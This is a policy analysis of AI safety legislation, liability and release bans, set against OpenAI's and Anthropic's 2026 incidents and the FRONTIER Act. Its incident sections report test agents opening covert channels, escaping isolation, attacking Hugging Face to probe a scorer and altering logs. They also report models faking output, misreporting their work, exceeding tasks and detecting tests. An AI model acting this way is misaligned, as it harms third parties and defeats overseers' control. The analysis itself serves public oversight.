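Supporters of binding rules point out that a company may want to hold back a dangerous model but feel unable to. The table gives invented payoffs for one company over one quarter, when it and a rival have each finished a model they privately think is too dangerous to release.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | $0 | Loses $250 million |
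| Company releases | Gains $400 million | Loses $50 million |

Releasing is worth $400 million more to a company than waiting if its rival waits, and $200 million more if its rival releases. So both companies release, and each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had waited, even before counting the danger to everyone else. A private agreement to wait might solve this, but competitors who agree to keep products off the market risk an antitrust suit.

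Disclosure does not change any number in the table, and it could even make the race worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build a very powerful AI, each able to speed up by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger rises with more teams, more hostility between them and, surprisingly, better information about one another's progress. The model assumes that the first team wins everything, which exaggerates the pressure in an ordinary software market. The transparency reports also come out on the day of release, when rivals can see the product anyway.

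A ban changes a company's choice only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. In this example, a fine would have to exceed $400 million to make waiting the better choice. The first version of the RAISE Act capped fines at $10 million for a first violation, and SB 1047's cap of 10% would have reached $400 million only for a model with $4 billion of training compute. An injunction would be a much stronger deterrent. If a judge ordered the model withdrawn after one week of a thirteen-week quarter, the company would keep about $31 million of its $400 million gain, less the fine and the cost of explaining itself to customers. It could also expect the same judge to order its rival's model withdrawn, which would reduce its fear of being the only one to wait.

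Companies have written this fear into their own policies. Anthropic's withdrawn pause pledge is one example. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to check first that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the heads of both companies joined calls for slower development in September 2026. This is fairly good evidence that they feel competitive pressure, although executives also have reasons to describe their choices as forced.

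### Who sets the standard?

Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees, wrote to California's leaders in August 2024 that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. People who share that view object to disclosure laws mainly because these laws hold a company to whatever standard it has chosen. The legislators who wanted audits in SB 53 had the same complaint.

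A company's standard for unacceptable risk can differ greatly from a legislature's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in effect contains a private ban on deploying any model that reaches its High threshold until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risk of severe harm. The 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first RAISE Act set its minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A release that risked an attack causing $20 billion in damage could therefore have violated New York's ban, even though that amount is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

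A committee of OpenAI's leaders advises on whether the company has minimised the risk enough. If the *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the state can penalise the company for breaking it, but the dispute would mostly be about whether OpenAI followed its own process. Under a ban, a judge could have decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable, whatever the committee thought.

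The usual argument against a fixed standard, which Anthropic made in 2024 and the California expert group largely repeated a year later, is that nobody yet knows the right one, so it is better to let companies try different standards and compare the results. This is persuasive for the details of testing, where a fixed rule could soon be out of date. It is less persuasive as a reason to let each company decide how many deaths make a harm severe, because that is not a technical question and legislators had already answered it in the statutes.

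### Paying after a catastrophe

Disclosure laws rely partly on the threat of being sued if something goes wrong. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell explains when that threat is enough. Lawsuits work well when the company knows more about the risk than the government does, and they save the cost of regulating people who never hurt anyone. They work badly when the company could not pay for the harm it causes, or when victims might never manage to sue.

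Frontier AI developers know far more than the state, but they could not pay for the worst cases. OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A pandemic that killed a million people would cost about $13 trillion at $13 million per death, roughly ten times the company's valuation. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, further deaths add nothing to what it expects to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent them. OpenAI could pay in full for a blackout costing $1.4 billion, however, so deterrence might work reasonably well in that case.

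Both bans let the attorney general go to court before any harm occurred, but neither fully solved the problem because neither state would have received notice of a launch.

Courts could also act before a catastrophe by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, as the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In effect, the company would pay in advance for a catastrophe it might not survive to pay for later. The proposal requires near misses serious enough to sue over and courts willing to extend punitive damages beyond their usual use. OpenAI's description of the July attack as a "warning shot" suggests that there will at least be plenty of near misses.

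### Three events in 2026

The table applies the dropped bans and SB 53, the only frontier law in force at the time, to what happened at OpenAI. It assumes all the models crossed the compute threshold.

| Event | The dropped bans | SB 53 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face, July | Probably nothing, because both exempted evaluation | Perhaps an incident report; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Disclosed its role on 21 July and delayed some training |
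| GPT-6 Astra, September | No release unless the remaining risk was reasonable | A published summary of the risk assessment; compliance with its own framework | Judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model with limits on access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No release or ordinary internal use if the risk was unreasonable | Nothing public about an unreleased model | Shelved the release and launched a successor fifty days later |

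### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some protections off to see what they could really do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model that did most of this was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

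A ban on releasing dangerous models would have done little here. New York's ban exempted evaluation without qualification, and the prototype had no customers. In California, the state could have argued that the evaluation was not "reasonable". On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders at OpenAI traced suspicious activity to agents in the same hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, the company repaired the system. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

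A judge might well have found that restarting the tests was unreasonable. The state would then have had to show an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even though the actual attack stole limited data and credentials. OpenAI's "warning shot" remark would have helped the state, because in it OpenAI concedes that such agents can take dangerous actions without human direction.

SB 1047's incident-reporting rule would have been more useful than its ban. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model had acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or because important controls had failed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. If those events met the test, OpenAI would have had to report them to California about six weeks before the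 attack. The company might have argued that a few agents exchanging notes fell far short of that standard, and in May that would have sounded reasonable.

SB 53 has no equivalent. Its closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July agents tried to alter logs of their own actions. Agents also faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied. However, these were simple trials, and Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report this.

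OpenAI told the public on 21 July, two days after its own monitoring flagged the activity. That was quick, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of other breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California's suit, the first by a state over the attacks, is about testing itself, so it addresses the problem more directly than either deployment ban would have.

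### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. New York's ban fits such a model unusually well. It excluded cyberattacks that people direct themselves, so it would have covered more of the danger from a more autonomous model.

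The rating alone would not have made the release unlawful, because OpenAI had done a good deal to reduce the remaining risk. It delayed parts of Astra's development, monitored the model for unauthorised actions, and limited its most advanced abilities to selected users. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

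A court would have had to decide whether an 8.5% success rate for attackers was low enough. Eight independent attempts at that rate would give an attacker a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, though, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that screen requests and tighter limits for accounts it considers risky. An attacker would also need much more than one answer to a forbidden question to attack a power grid successfully. On the published evidence, an attorney general would probably have struggled to prove that the release was unreasonable, particularly because the public gained a very capable model for ordinary work.

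Still, a ban could have given a judge the final say. OpenAI announced that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and under SB 53 that largely settled the matter. Under a ban, the company would have made the same judgement knowing that it might have to defend it in court.

Either ban would also have applied after launch, making continued release unlawful if a change made the risk unreasonable. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder legitimate users more than it ultimately intended, and planned to adjust them and widen access. SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model, so a company can probably relax its filters or admit more users without publishing another.

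### GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September OpenAI shelved the next version, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

No state law required this, unless OpenAI's own framework did. The public learned of the decision because OpenAI chose to discuss it. Under the dropped bans, whether OpenAI could release the model would have depended on how its faults combined with its abilities. A model that ignores the limits of its task and has something like Astra's hacking skill is more alarming than an assistant that exaggerates its work on a spreadsheet, which is a nuisance. Agents behaving roughly like the former had attacked Hugging Face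 in July. The state might have had a case against a release, but OpenAI would have held the evidence.

OpenAI's decision to withhold an upgrade while Anthropic was a close rival counts against the claim that companies under competitive pressure cannot hold back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and that it is pacing development and release as a result. But OpenAI was already selling the model it would have upgraded, so this was a smaller sacrifice than giving up the only product in a new market. It also acted while state investigators and reporters were paying close attention. One decision in those conditions is weak evidence of what a less prominent company would do, or what OpenAI itself would do with a rival far ahead.

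On 17 November, the day after California sued, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It also rated this model Critical for cyber risk, and tightened the default restrictions on hacking requests so far that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes the remaining faults listed in the company's safety document. In early tests, the new model was easier to trick into breaking its rules than GPT-6 Astra, and it more often left out obstacles it had met when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it.

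OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. Disclosure lets the public read about these problems and debate them. Under a ban, the attorney general could also have asked a judge whether OpenAI should have waited to deploy the model until it understood them.

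## Which newer proposals would let a government block a release?

Three federal proposals from 2026 would let the government block a release: the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, a bill that three senators have been negotiating, and a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Neither chamber has passed any of them. A New York state bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would let regulators restrict some computing.

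The dropped clauses put the duty on the developer, so an unreasonably risky release would have been unlawful from its first day, even if no official had noticed it. Under the federal proposals, a release is lawful until an official or a judge orders the company to stop. A company that has received no order knows its release is lawful, which answers much of the complaint about vagueness. But it also has less reason to hold back a model the government has not examined, because the worst it can usually expect is an order to withdraw the model. The power to block a release therefore depends on what officials know and whether they are willing to act.

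### The halt in June 2026

The federal government has already forced a frontier model off the market without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

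Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But companies selling to the public rarely know their customers' nationalities, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying.

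According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. This is the company's account of evidence it says it received only verbally. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), and access resumed the next day.

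The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order is also a poor model for a power to block unsafe releases, because export controls depend on who receives a technology, and Congress has exempted most decisions under them from ordinary court review. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

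### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

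The bill defines catastrophic risk using SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage, but adds cyber weapons to the list of ways a model could cause that harm. The definition could therefore include a model that helps six people black out two states, which New York's original ban did not cover.

The word "imminent" may limit the power to block a release less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster can be years away. A model that gives attackers a 1% chance of success each year could then qualify on the day of its release. The Secretary or a court might instead conclude that Congress chose "imminent" because it wanted the disaster to be close. How often the power was available would depend largely on which reading they adopted.

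Every halt would begin with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided there was no time. If the Secretary serves an order on 1 March, for example, the company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days, by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written statement of the facts and reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

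At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Except on constitutional grounds, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, so the Secretary could stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it to a judge. The bill does require materially different facts for a second provisional order against the same activity.

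Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge could set the order aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The judge would review whether the Secretary reasoned properly from the evidence, without deciding afresh how dangerous the model is. This would require much less of the government than the dropped bans, under which the state would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable.

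Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Forty-five days could cost $450 million, more than the $400 million the company in the earlier invented example gained by releasing first. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also face up to ten years in prison.

An order could stop short of a ban by allowing a model only for certain users or only with specified safeguards, which would suit a case like GPT-6 Astra better than complete withdrawal. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so, like SB 1047, it could do little about weights that strangers had already downloaded.

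### How the Secretary would find out

The bill would require developers to report a "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if it hurt nobody. Under the dropped clauses, a state might have learned of a dangerous model only after its launch. OpenAI's escaped agents would probably have counted as a "loss of control" several weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, although the bill does not define the phrase. The Secretary could then have restricted the testing, which both dropped bans largely exempted.

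Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by Commerce. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that developers below these thresholds would need only an audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. The evaluators would report at least every six months and cover internal use. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

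These evaluators would ask whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This standard comes close to defining unreasonable risk. It also settles whether benefits count, which SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act left open.

However, the bill does not make it unlawful to release a model that fails this test. For example, a model might bring $400 million of benefit a year and carry a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack killing 5,000 people. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year, or $650 million at $13 million per death, so the evaluator should find the precautions inadequate. The developer would have to state within 14 days how it intended to respond, and publish a redacted copy of the evaluator's report. It could keep selling the model unless the Secretary found the risk imminent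 or new regulations required it to act. A deployment prohibition would have covered such models.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They have not published the text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its reported terms. Developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

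Of the three federal proposals, the senators' pact looks most like SB 1047, which also combined a duty of care with a way to stop a release. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That would move some of the work of proving safety to the company, which holds most of the evidence. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

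*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In late November Cruz still hoped that the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

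### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's proposal, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law-firm summary of the private draft. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. That list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which both dropped bans covered.

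Evaluators registered with the department would review developers regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. According to the article, Anthropic would be subject to the rules it was proposing.

Like SB 1047, the draft would let an official ask a judge to halt a release before any harm occurs, a power Anthropic criticised in the earlier bill. But under the draft, only one federal department could ask, and only over imminent risks. These limits are similar to what Anthropic proposed in 2024, so its position has changed less than the new bill might suggest.

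A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Having a judge hear evidence first would protect companies better than the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, but it would also make the power slower and harder to use. By Anthropic's account of the June case, the government would have had to persuade a judge that a technique for finding minor software flaws put more than 50 people or $1 billion at imminent risk.

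The table compares the three. "Not public" means that neither a text nor a published summary settles the point.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal government; official not public | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Standard for a halt | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Model judged unsafe | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
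| Proof | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Not public | Enough to persuade the judge; exact standard not public |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Not public | Not public |
| Challenge | Commerce hearing, then federal court | Federal court | Not public |
| Effect on state laws | Displaces developers' duties in three areas | Overrides state AI laws; extent not public | Overrides some laws in the same three areas |
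| Status, December 2026 | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Not introduced | Not introduced |

### Would a new law end improvised halts?

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft try to prevent a repeat of what happened in June. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to strike down any other attempt.

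That protection depends on the reason an official gives. If a future Secretary again cited foreigners' access to sensitive technology, the company would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Anthropic's draft sounds firmer because it would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, but Commerce imposed the June controls.

The new procedure might not be quicker either. If the June directive had been a provisional order under section 8, Anthropic could have waited until 22 July for the result of its hearing, whereas Commerce actually ended the restrictions on 30 June. The company would, however, have received written reasons and, in most cases, a chance to fix the problem first.

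Another problem is that use of the power would depend on who is commerce secretary. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight, so its secretary might rarely use the power on safety grounds, while a different one might use it too readily. A deployment prohibition enforced by state attorneys general would not have depended on one federal appointee.

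### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. These areas cover most of SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill doesn't define "new", so states could argue that the duties they have already enacted don't count.

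A ban on deployment does not fit neatly into any of the three areas. Read literally, the July text would displace much of California's disclosure law but leave the state free to pass SB 1047's ban again. Developers would have two good arguments that such a ban is still preempted. The bill's list of powers that states keep implies that states cannot impose duties on developers over the release of a model, and a court might decide that a state ban conflicts with the Secretary's power under section 8. The question is open, and the drafters probably did not intend to leave states free to pass such a ban.

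State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and sue over breaches of the federal reporting rules, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. They could seek an injunction and up to $1 million for each day of a violation. SB 53 offers neither remedy when a developer fails to follow its framework.

In June Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier version, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could displace all three state frontier laws. At a debate on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the three-year limit, describing it as part of the current bill,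 as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The July text covers fewer subjects than the draft but has no end date.

Trahan now wants to let stricter state laws stay in force. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state rules, an approach known as floor preemption. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state ban on dangerous releases would have a good claim to stay in force under this approach, since it is more protective than a federal law without such a ban.

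*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but the existing bill expires with the current Congress in early January, and President Trump could veto its successor. His administration also disagrees sharply with Trahan on preemption, as the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws shows.

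### Other federal bills

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes how several members of Congress want stronger powers or outright bans. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, much as SB 1047 would have, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Secretary could do so only after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents, so this power would not prevent the first such incident.

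The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would forbid the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal safety agency. It defines superintelligence by abilities such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. Nobody would have to estimate the chance of a disaster, which was the hardest part of applying the dropped bans. But the bill would also forbid a model with these abilities that its developer had made safe. Depending on how strictly officials read the definition, it might cover models that companies already use.

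Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will join the House in January. Crowell & Moring's summary of his agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them, but no ban on risky releases.

### New York, New Mexico, California and Utah

Among the newer state bills, New York's RAISE Act 2.0 comes closest to letting regulators halt a release. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the first act, introduced it with Assemblymember Jordan Wright. It would require companies to assess risks every 90 days, submit to state-licensed safety examiners and report quarterly on how far AI is automating their research. According to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, regulators could "restrict certain computing activities when serious risks arise". That power suits a training run or a large group of research agents better than a product launch, though regulators might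 argue that answering customers' requests also counts as computing.

The bill would turn the amended act's maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million into daily penalties. PYMNTS, a payments news site, calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. That is about 5% of a month's revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year. The bill would also require yearly outside audits and cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. These provisions would restore some of what the sponsors lost in 2025, but neither account mentions reviving the deployment ban. The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee at the start of November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when a new legislative term begins in January.

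New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, and state representative Linda Serrato plan to introduce a bill in the 2027 session that, as announced, includes civil penalties but no ban or power to halt a model. They announced it after learning from a newspaper in September that an OpenAI system had tried to breach the University of New Mexico's digital library in May. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push* reports that large companies would have to send the state a risk assessment 30 days before training a frontier model and report any loss of control within 24 hours. An assessment written before training cannot contain test results, but the attorney general would learn from it which company to watch and when.

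California state Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have outsiders verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. Developers would still decide whether to release their models.

Utah's HB 286 was milder still. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, but it would not have let the state halt a release. The White House nevertheless wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, and its author, Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.
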